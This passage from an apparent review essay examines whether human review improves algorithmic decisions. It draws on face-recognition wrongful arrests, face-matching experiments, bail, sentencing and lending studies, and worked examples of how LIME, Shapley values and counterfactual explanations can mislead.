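In a similar British case, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary committed 100 miles from his home. His arrest shows that a trained operator and an investigating officer can both fail to reject a match to an innocent man.

The American count is a minimum, because police do not always disclose a face search and defendants who plead guilty may never learn of it. The count cannot show how often face searches go wrong, because nobody has published the number of arrests that follow them. It comes from an organisation that is suing over such arrests, though most of the cases it lists have been in the national news.

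Several of the departments already had a rule against what their officers did. Jacksonville Beach's policy called face search results "strictly investigative leads", but the ACLU says it did not explain how officers had to confirm them. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a face match. His lawyers say the arresting officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

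### What the court decided in Osorio v. Kilmer

A federal judge in Kentucky has considered whether the American constitution allows an arrest on a face match alone. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank at the time. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had relied solely on face recognition. Florence's policy was to treat matches only as leads.

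Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge S. Chad Meredith refused in November 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his view that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time.

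Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who signs a warrant is also a human reviewer, and she can't question a match if the application doesn't show how weak the evidence is.

When a defendant asks for dismissal, an American court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a remedy, so the ruling did not decide that Kilmer broke the law. Osorio still has to prove the claims, and Kilmer can raise immunity again once the facts are clearer. A district court's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

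A ban on arrests without corroboration does not define what counts as corroboration. In a case like Dillon's, an officer can cite a witness who chose the same man as the software. A court would have to look at how the man got into the line-up to see that the witness's choice largely repeated the software's result.

### Checking a match by eye

An officer can also reject a false match by comparing the two faces. Several experiments have tested how well people do this when they know a system's result. All used one-to-one matching, in which participants decide whether two photographs show the same person.

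Howard and colleagues gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces. They left out 33 people who failed to answer two easy questions about celebrities correctly. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or a human. The researchers had made up the labels. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right 50% of the time.

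Volunteers shown photographs of two different people wrongly called them the same person 19% of the time without a label, 25% when the label was "same", and 17% when it was "different". The labels changed how readily volunteers answered "same" (their criterion), but their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones (sensitivity, or d′) was about the same in all three conditions. Some of the change in their answers was reasonable, since nobody had told them that the labels were worthless.

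Labels from a human had as much influence as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's. An officer who hears that a colleague has confirmed a match may therefore be as easily swayed as one who sees the software's answer. That weakens a procedure in which several people check the same match in turn.

### Better than people alone, worse than the system alone

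Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with volunteers in Britain using labels that were usually right, because made-up labels can't show whether a good system helps. In one, 53 people first judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84 with a system's answer on the screen. They knew the system was right 97.6% of the time and that they should correct its mistakes. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while a control group without help stayed at 75%, so practice does not explain the gain.

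The system alone would have made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while people using it made about 14. At most two of their errors could have come from accepting the system's mistakes, so at least 12 came from rejecting a correct answer. Their accuracy also fell on the pairs that the system got wrong, by about 15 percentage points when it had labelled two different people as the same.

In a later experiment, Carragher and Hancock tested whether people fail to correct a system only when the faces are hard for everyone. They made a 90.5% accurate system err only on the pairs that people found easiest, which more than 89% of people working alone had judged correctly. Participants still often did not correct its errors. This is strong evidence that people do not reliably catch a machine's errors, even when the errors are obvious to a human eye.

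Hua and colleagues added time pressure. Their 129 participants, all living in the United States, saw each of 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Seeing the system's answer raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Final accuracy was 77.6% with two seconds, 79.3% with five and 79.8% with ten.

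| Test | People using the system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock's test with "same" or "different" labels | 53 | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| The same test with a similarity score added | 48 | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Hua and colleagues' test with time limits | 129 | 92.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

According to the counts that Hua and colleagues published, the system made six mistakes in 78 pairs. The average participant corrected only one or two of these mistakes and rejected about 12 of the system's 72 correct answers. To improve on the system's 92.3% accuracy, reviewers would have to be more than 12 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, but these participants were only about one and a half times as likely to do so.

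Participants were more likely to follow the system when they were unsure. This is sensible, but being unsure didn't help them judge whether the system was right. Among people who had said they were guessing, 30% changed their answer to match the system when it was right, and 33% did so when it was wrong.

Shorter time limits made people change their answers to agree with the system more often, but Hua and colleagues did not find that people accepted significantly more of its mistakes. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the system made only two mistakes for each time limit. On those pairs, participants lost 44% of their correct answers when given two seconds, 45% when given five and 31% when given ten, so a larger experiment might well find an effect.

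People can contribute something useful, even though the average team did poorly. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which averaging the separate judgements of people and algorithms was more accurate than either alone. People evidently notice things that algorithms miss, but they lose much of that advantage when they decide, face by face, whether to accept the algorithm's answer.

### Accuracy figures, rare impostors and similarity scores

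Kokje and colleagues tested in three experiments whether a different presentation would help. In the first, 94 participants, mostly German university students, judged 192 pairs of faces with and without a system that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers told them its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. The system generally helped, but its stated accuracy did not significantly affect their performance. When the system was wrong, people did worse than they had without it.

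This suggests that showing officers an accuracy figure will not by itself make them trust the system the right amount. Participants did worse than the system on average, but individual results varied widely. With the system's help, between 30 and 40 of the 94 participants outperformed it, depending on what they had been told about its accuracy, and 30 outperformed it without help. Some reviewers may therefore do better than the system even if the average reviewer does not.

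The second experiment varied how often the two faces in a pair belonged to different people. In most laboratory tests, half the pairs show different people, but very few travellers at a border carry someone else's passport. The 78 participants were tested with mismatched pairs making up 50%, 10% or 5% of the total. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people became more inclined to say "match" when impostors were rare. With so few impostors in the test, the difficulty of one or two pairs could have affected the result. On a police candidate list, by contrast, most or all of the faces belong to the wrong person.

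In the third experiment, 75 participants saw the system's answer with and without a similarity percentage. The percentage raised average accuracy by about one point. All of the benefit came when the system was right, because people followed the system more often when they saw the percentage. When the system was wrong, they did slightly worse with the percentage, although that difference could have been chance. Carragher and Hancock's participants were also less accurate than the system when they saw its scores. A score of 93% may make an officer more confident in a false match without helping her see that it is false.

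### How far the results apply to police

The participants in these studies were volunteers, but ordinary professional experience seems to give little protection against such errors. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. On other tests they were no more accurate than students or the general public. Some officers did very well, but their success was unrelated to how long they had worked or how much training they had.

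Police work differs from the experiments in ways that could make officers perform better or worse than the participants. Hua and colleagues' participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, whereas an investigator can study them for days. An investigator may also take more care over a decision that could put someone in jail. But most of the test photographs were clearer than the average security-camera still, and an officer under pressure to solve a crime has a reason to want the match to be right.

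Accuracy in these tests also gives equal weight to both kinds of error, although a wrongful arrest does more harm than a lost lead. None of these experiments measured how many false matches and how many true matches officers reject in real searches, and researchers would need both numbers to judge whether police review is worth having.

The largest difference is that the volunteers had only the faces to compare. O'Connell could have compared the pictures for hours without being able to rule Dillon out, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man he was trying to identify. He could have learned much more by asking why a regular customer in Jacksonville Beach would live in Fort Myers.

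## What judges, public officials and loan officers do with a recommendation

Unlike the volunteers in the face-matching tests, judges and loan officers usually have information about a case that the model doesn't use, which should make their overrides better. Many of them also override often. Premise 4 of the review argument, that correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones, therefore depends on whether they override the model in the right cases.

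### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided 37,855 bail cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A points system calculated the scores from facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges. The report recommended detention for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else.

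The report also contained facts that the points system did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided based on this report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

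A judge may override because she is stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers, without thinking that the tool has misjudged anyone. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

gap = M(judge) − M(algorithm, releasing the same share)

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or get arrested again, a rate of 20%. If she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores instead, perhaps 12 would have done so, or 15%. Strictness can't explain the five-point gap because both choices release 80 people.

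Some of the algorithm's 80 are people whom the judge detained, so nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. The researchers got around this by using the judges' rotation, which sent similar defendants to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. If one judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, her cases show roughly how that whole group behaves. Where no judge did so, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to 100% release. They repeated this for a series of score cut-offs. Without the chance assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

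Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about six points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The averages also suggest that experienced judges did worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved, or about 13.2 cases per 100 defendants. The researchers estimated that releasing everybody would have produced 14.7 cases per 100. Releasing the 17 who were jailed would therefore have added only about 1.5 cases, a rate of about 9%, so on this estimate the detained defendants were less likely to misbehave than the released ones. The 9% is rough, since an error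 of one point in the 14.7 would change it by about six points.

The law required judges to aim only at preventing misconduct, but they might have cared more about preventing violent crime than missed court dates. The researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society and still found that 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. In a version of the analysis that relied less on extrapolation, the figure was at least 87%.

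### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify these judges reliably, so the researchers took a group who very probably did worse than the algorithm and compared them with everyone else. The difference between judges was not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for noise).

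The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. They also didn't differ significantly in experience, sex, race or political party. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The groups did differ in how they used the facts the score left out. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to race and other demographic facts, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

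Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was about 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed.

Some of the better judges' apparent skill at prediction may come from the treatment they order. They were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If a treatment order keeps a defendant out of trouble, the case counts as a correct release even if the judge predicted the risk no better than the algorithm did. This hardly matters for the argument about review, since the judge improves on the algorithm either way, but it affects what a court should teach the weaker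 judges.

A court cannot find its good reviewers by counting overrides, because the two groups overrode equally often. It would have to track the outcome of each override for years, and even then most individual records would be too short to assess. Pretrial officers in the city could also recommend overriding the tool before the judge saw the report. They did so in about 8% of cases, and nearly always asked for harsher treatment. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) traces such overrides to the personal, professional and organisational pressures on pretrial officers.

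### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers can also give judges the score in some cases and withhold it in others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, the points table for use before trial. A formula turned its ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return. Clerks gave the judge a printout of the ratings and the recommendation only when the case number was even.

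The first year of the trial covered 1,891 cases. The preliminary results show little overall effect:

| | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Defendants who missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Defendants with new criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |

Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the printout made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high ratings.

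*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same trial, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the printout and about 75% with it. Most of the agreement would therefore have existed without any advice, which is another reason to distrust acceptance rates like the 95% that critics quote about VioGén.

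The extra agreement did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as an error if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved, or a signature bond on someone who would not have. The error rate was about the same with and without the printout. Always following the recommendation would have done worse than the judge did, and the difference was significant for missed court dates and new violent crime.

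The bail study asked a different question, so its result can differ from this one without contradicting it. The formula in Dane County recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Since fewer than three in ten defendants missed court, and about as few committed a new offence, a harsher rule will usually impose cash bail on more people who would have done neither, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. The Wisconsin result is good evidence that the court should not automate the formula's recommendation, but much weaker evidence that the judge was better at telling who was dangerous.

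The judge in Dane County also had more information than judges in the other city, who generally decided before hearing from anybody. A police officer's sworn account of the arrest was available in every case, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job and family. In *Man and machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre (2026) concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

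### Sentencing in Virginia

A judge may have good reasons to depart from a risk score at sentencing, even if the score predicts reoffending well. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, whose courts began using risk scores for certain felonies in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison. If someone scored below a cut-off, the guidelines recommended an alternative such as probation.

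Judges paid attention to the score. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative received one. Punishment shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones. This should have reduced crime if judges had learned something new from the scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending.

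Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less blameworthy. After the tool arrived, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In the researchers' simulation of judges who always followed the tool, it rose by 15 points. In the final version of the study, published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that always following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

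A researcher who counted only prediction errors would treat every lenient decision for a 19-year-old rated high-risk as a bad override. Whether the leniency was a mistake depends on the purpose of punishment, which a risk score cannot determine. This is less of a problem in the bail study, because judges there had only one lawful aim. But Stevenson and Doleac suspect that reluctance to jail teenagers affects bail decisions too, so some decisions that economists have called errors may reflect a different goal.

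### Following advice when it fits a stereotype

Officials can also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. For example, a caseworker might accept a high fraud score for an immigrant family but question the same score for a family like her own.

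Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias in their three experiments in the Netherlands, which had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about the employment of schoolteachers, using a prediction of a teacher's performance and other information that cast doubt on it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

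The comparison can show only whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert. It would not detect people who give too much weight to all advice, because they would follow both equally. In the face-matching experiments, labels from people and from computers likewise swayed volunteers about equally.

The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. In the second experiment, people followed a prediction more often when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, which used the same design with civil servants, showed no such pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose whom to check, and had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal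 had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. Civil servants may differ from the public for reasons unrelated to the scandal, or the second experiment's finding may have been due to chance.

Some court records fit the idea that stereotypes affect how judges use recommendations. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Albright found that in Kentucky, recommendations to be lenient widened the gap in how judges treated Black and white defendants with identical scores. Neither finding proves that stereotypes caused these differences, since the judges knew other facts about each case that might differ by race.

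Reviewers can also reduce such gaps. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, but the workers' judgement narrowed it to 9%. Selective adherence is therefore possible in any office, but nobody has shown that officials generally practise it.

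### One college applicant, two scores

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a highly selective American university to test whether arbitrary variation in a score changes experts' decisions. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores. If the decision changes with the model, the person's future depends partly on a technical choice unrelated to her.

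The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of applicants and the other on two years, but otherwise built them the same way. Both models scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and their scores differed about 73% of the time, typically by one or two points. For each of 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions round, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who didn't know which model it came from. This design let the researchers avoid deliberately showing anyone a score from a worse model.

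Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score rather than the lower one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.21). The effect also didn't grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, though it should have if officers were relying on the score.

Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment rules out mechanical deference, which would have turned every difference in score into a difference in outcome, but not a modest influence on a small number of applicants.

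The experiment also cannot distinguish officers who read the score sensibly from officers who barely looked at it. An officer who ignores the score avoids passing on its noise but also loses its information. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, never as a recommendation, and officers also had essays and reference letters. A loan officer whose screen shows "decline" works under very different conditions. The result supports premise 2, that the reviewer judges independently, for this kind of office. It has no bearing on premise 1, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer against which to count errors.

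### Loan officers

There is little field evidence on loan officers. The bail study's method would work for lending only if chance determined whether an applicant got a strict or a lenient officer, and if the lender shared its records.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Machine + Man*, a field experiment by Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta (2020). They gave a randomly chosen group of business lenders more freedom to adjust the output of a machine-generated credit model, and concluded that this discretion could improve on the model. The result gives some support to the argument for human review, but these lenders might know a good deal about their business customers that no model had recorded. An officer reviewing a stranger's application for a car loan has less of that knowledge to add.

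In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar (2013) studied a bank that introduced credit scores for a random selection of small-business loan applications, which its committees reviewed. With the scores, committees got through more work, referred fewer decisions to managers and made more profitable loans. They also worked harder when they had not yet seen the score but expected to. Some of the benefit therefore came from effort rather than information, perhaps because managers could compare the committee's decision with the score.

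Loan officers who are forbidden to override a model may change its inputs instead. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a bank that approved loans on the score alone and paid its officers by the volume they lent. When an application fell short, officers often changed the details they had entered and ran the score again until it passed, so the bank's records would have shown perfect compliance with the model. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default.

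These studies cover defaults and profits, but they don't include enough information to calculate how many good and bad recommendations a consumer loan officer overturns. In hiring, a roughly similar commercial setting, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018, cited by Angelova and colleagues) found that managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees. Lenders may have better evidence in their own override records, but they have little reason to publish it.

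### When a person and a machine beat either alone

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations. This loss was concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as reviewers do, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

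Across the experiments, people working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when people were the better judges, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that publication bias may have affected the results. Most of the experiments also took place outside real institutions, with volunteers who had no responsibility for the people concerned.

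This pattern weakens the argument for review, because organisations often buy a model when it outperforms their staff. The losses are consistent with the evidence of over-reliance, because the same reviewer can both accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Over-reliance alone wouldn't produce them, since people who trusted a better machine completely would at least match it. Suppose a reviewer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones and follows 70% of them, more or less at random. She will accept 70% of the wrong outputs, which looks like over-reliance, and reject 30% of the right ones, which looks like under-reliance. If her manager warns her to be more sceptical and she follows only half, she will accept 50% of the wrong outputs and reject 50% of the right ones, without becoming any better at telling them apart. With a model that is right 92 times in 100, rejecting right outputs soon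 causes more errors than accepting wrong ones. Many of the people in the face-matching tests behaved somewhat like this reviewer, and so did the weaker bail judges.

The most hopeful examples of reviewers who do better come from child welfare. Lee and colleagues describe another study of hotline screening, in which the software sometimes showed a mistaken estimate of a child's risk. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is rare evidence from real work for premise 1, that reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) with the opposite result, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

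*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child welfare workers, finds that workers and an algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. Judging by the workers' discussion notes, one reason may be that they shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, whatever risk the algorithm had predicted.

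## What explanation methods compute and where they mislead

Reviewers might correctly override a model more often if they knew why it produced each output. Software can give reasons for the outputs of almost any model, and lenders already send such reasons to the applicants they refuse. These reasons are useful only if they accurately describe how the model works, and they often answer a narrower question than the reader has in mind.

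### What people want to know

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know how the model works overall, why it gave this output, or what would have changed the output. A regulator looking for discrimination needs to know how a lender's model treats applicants overall. A loan officer checking one refusal needs to know what drove it, and the applicant needs to know what to do before applying again. These answers can differ. Past bankruptcies may count heavily in the model but have no effect on someone who has never been bankrupt. Age may be the main reason for a refusal, but the applicant cannot change it. People can read all three answers directly from an interpretable model, but they need separate software to explain other models.

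An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to the reader, without being faithful, meaning that it identifies what drove the output. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but the loan officer's screen gives high debt as the reason. The officer will probably accept it, since high debt is a sensible reason to refuse a loan. A faithful explanation can look absurd, for example if it shows that a model relies on the number printed on the application form. Such an explanation is especially useful because it exposes a fault. Readers can judge plausibility for themselves, but someone has to test the model to check faithfulness.

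### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a refused applicant, the software works as follows:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of her application, replacing some of her details with other values.
2. It runs every copy through the lender's model and records the score.
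3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles her real application.
4. It finds the weighted sum of a few inputs that best reproduces the recorded scores, with errors on the closest copies counting most.

LIME fits a simple model g by minimising Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]², where f(z) is the lender's score for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's estimate of it, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. The multipliers in g are the explanation, for example "high debt −25, low income −20". This kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs.

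The result describes the model only as accurately as the weighted sum fits it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's behaviour changes sharply among very similar applicants, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the procedure itself adds uncertainty. For instance, the software chooses the copies at random, so a second run can produce somewhat different numbers.

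### Shapley values and a refused loan

The most widely used alternative comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to models in a method called SHAP. The inputs are the players, and they share the difference between this applicant's score and a baseline, which in SHAP is the model's average score. The share of input i is

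φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the software fills in the rest from the baseline. In words, the software starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. It records how much the score changes when it switches input i, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

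Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt, and a higher score is better. The baseline is a single average applicant.

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 60 |
| Low | Average | 50 |
| Average | High | 50 |
| Low | High | 20 |

An applicant with a low income and high debt scores 20. If the software includes her income first, the score falls from 60 to 50. If it includes her debt first, her income then lowers the score from 50 to 20. The average of these two changes, −10 and −30, is −20, which is income's share. The same calculation gives −20 for debt, and the two shares add up to the full drop from 60 to 20.

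An average income would have earned her 30 more points, not the 20 she might reasonably infer from the Shapley values, and the same is true of average debt. Low income and high debt each cost 10 points alone, and the combination costs another 20. Shapley values split those 20 points equally between the two, but she would regain all 20 by bringing either one to the average. The values fairly divide up the score she got, but they do not predict the score she would get after a change.

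Shapley values also don't depend on the lender's threshold. Hers are −20 and −20 whether the threshold is 45 or 55, even though either correction is enough for approval at 45 and she needs both at 55.

LIME's answer for the same applicant depends on how it weights the four versions in the table. If it weights them equally, it also gives −20 for each factor. If it gives almost all the weight to her own application and the two versions that differ from it by one detail, the result is nearly −30 for each. Both results describe the model correctly, but over different ranges.

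Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values because no other attribution of this kind has all three properties they consider desirable. The shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more. None of these properties guarantees that an applicant will learn what to change. Lundberg and Lee also replaced LIME's original weights, which were a rule of thumb, with weights that make its calculation produce Shapley values.

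### Turning the numbers into a letter

American law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that a notice lists no more than four. A lender can rank the inputs by how many points each one took off the score and convert the top few into stock phrases. In the example, the letter would give "insufficient income" and "too much existing debt". Both reasons are true, but the letter omits that half of the lost points came from the combination and that the applicant needs to fix only one of the two problems.

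A counterfactual explanation states what would have to have been different for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it by the "closest possible world" in which the person gets the result she wanted. The software searches for the smallest change to her application that would reach the threshold. It might return, "With an average income, you would have been approved."

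This statement is more useful to her than the list of reasons, but it does not mention debt, which she might find easier to change. Whether she is told about income or debt depends on how the developer measures distance, such as whether £5,000 more income counts as a smaller change than £3,000 less debt. Wachter and colleagues point out that several different counterfactuals may inform a person better than one. Even then, real changes have side effects the calculation may ignore. Moving to a better-paid job would raise her income but also shorten her time with her current employer, and some models count a short time against an applicant. The lender may also have changed its model by the time she reapplies.

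Neither the reasons nor the counterfactual would show a loan officer whether the refusal was right. To judge whether this applicant would repay, the officer needs evidence about her, such as a payslip that wasn't part of the model's input.

A list of reasons for a decision can leave out the inputs that could change it. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) describe a person whom a model refused credit. The list gave the four inputs with the largest SHAP values, but the person could not change some of them, such as age, and changing any of the others would never have led to approval. Two other inputs, monthly income and the number of credit lines, could have changed the result, but neither was on the list.

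Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by the share of possible changes to each one that would lead to approval. Suppose a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve him with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that input scores 1, while no change to his age would, so age scores 0. The method can also show that a person has no way to get approved. In one of their examples, the most accurate model refuses everybody aged 60 or over, whatever their savings, so advising them to save more would be pointless. However, the scores treat every possible change as equally likely, even though clearing three loans is usually harder than clearing one.

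### Choosing the baseline

The same model can give an applicant different reasons for its decision if the lender compares her with a different person. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo (2022), recommends Baseline Shapley, which compares the applicant with one reference applicant and needs only a limited number of model runs. They note that the reasons are easy to find when a model simply adds up its inputs, but difficult when the inputs interact.

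Suppose the lender replaces the average applicant with a reference who has a low income and average debt and scores 50. The refused applicant has the same income, so income now gets 0 and debt gets the whole −30. Her letter would list only debt. With a reference who has an average income and high debt, the letter would list only income. The shares add up correctly in all three cases, but that does not show that the lender chose a suitable reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this point about comparisons with applicants who passed. It adds that a lender who groups related inputs may not know which one to name. For example, a large share for credit cards could mean that the applicant owes too much, has a low limit, or uses too much of it.

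### Inputs that move together

Developers also have to choose how to fill in the inputs that SHAP has not yet added. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe two common versions. The interventional version draws the missing values from all applicants, while the observational version draws them only from applicants who share the details already added.

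Interventional and observational SHAP give the same result if the inputs are unrelated, but inputs such as income and postcode are usually related. Suppose a model uses income and never reads the postcode, and each postcode in the data contains people of only one income. A low income lowers the applicant's score by 20 points. Interventional SHAP gives −20 to income and 0 to postcode. Observational SHAP gives −10 to each, because someone who knows the postcode can work out the income. An applicant who reads the second result would wrongly think that her address had lowered her score.

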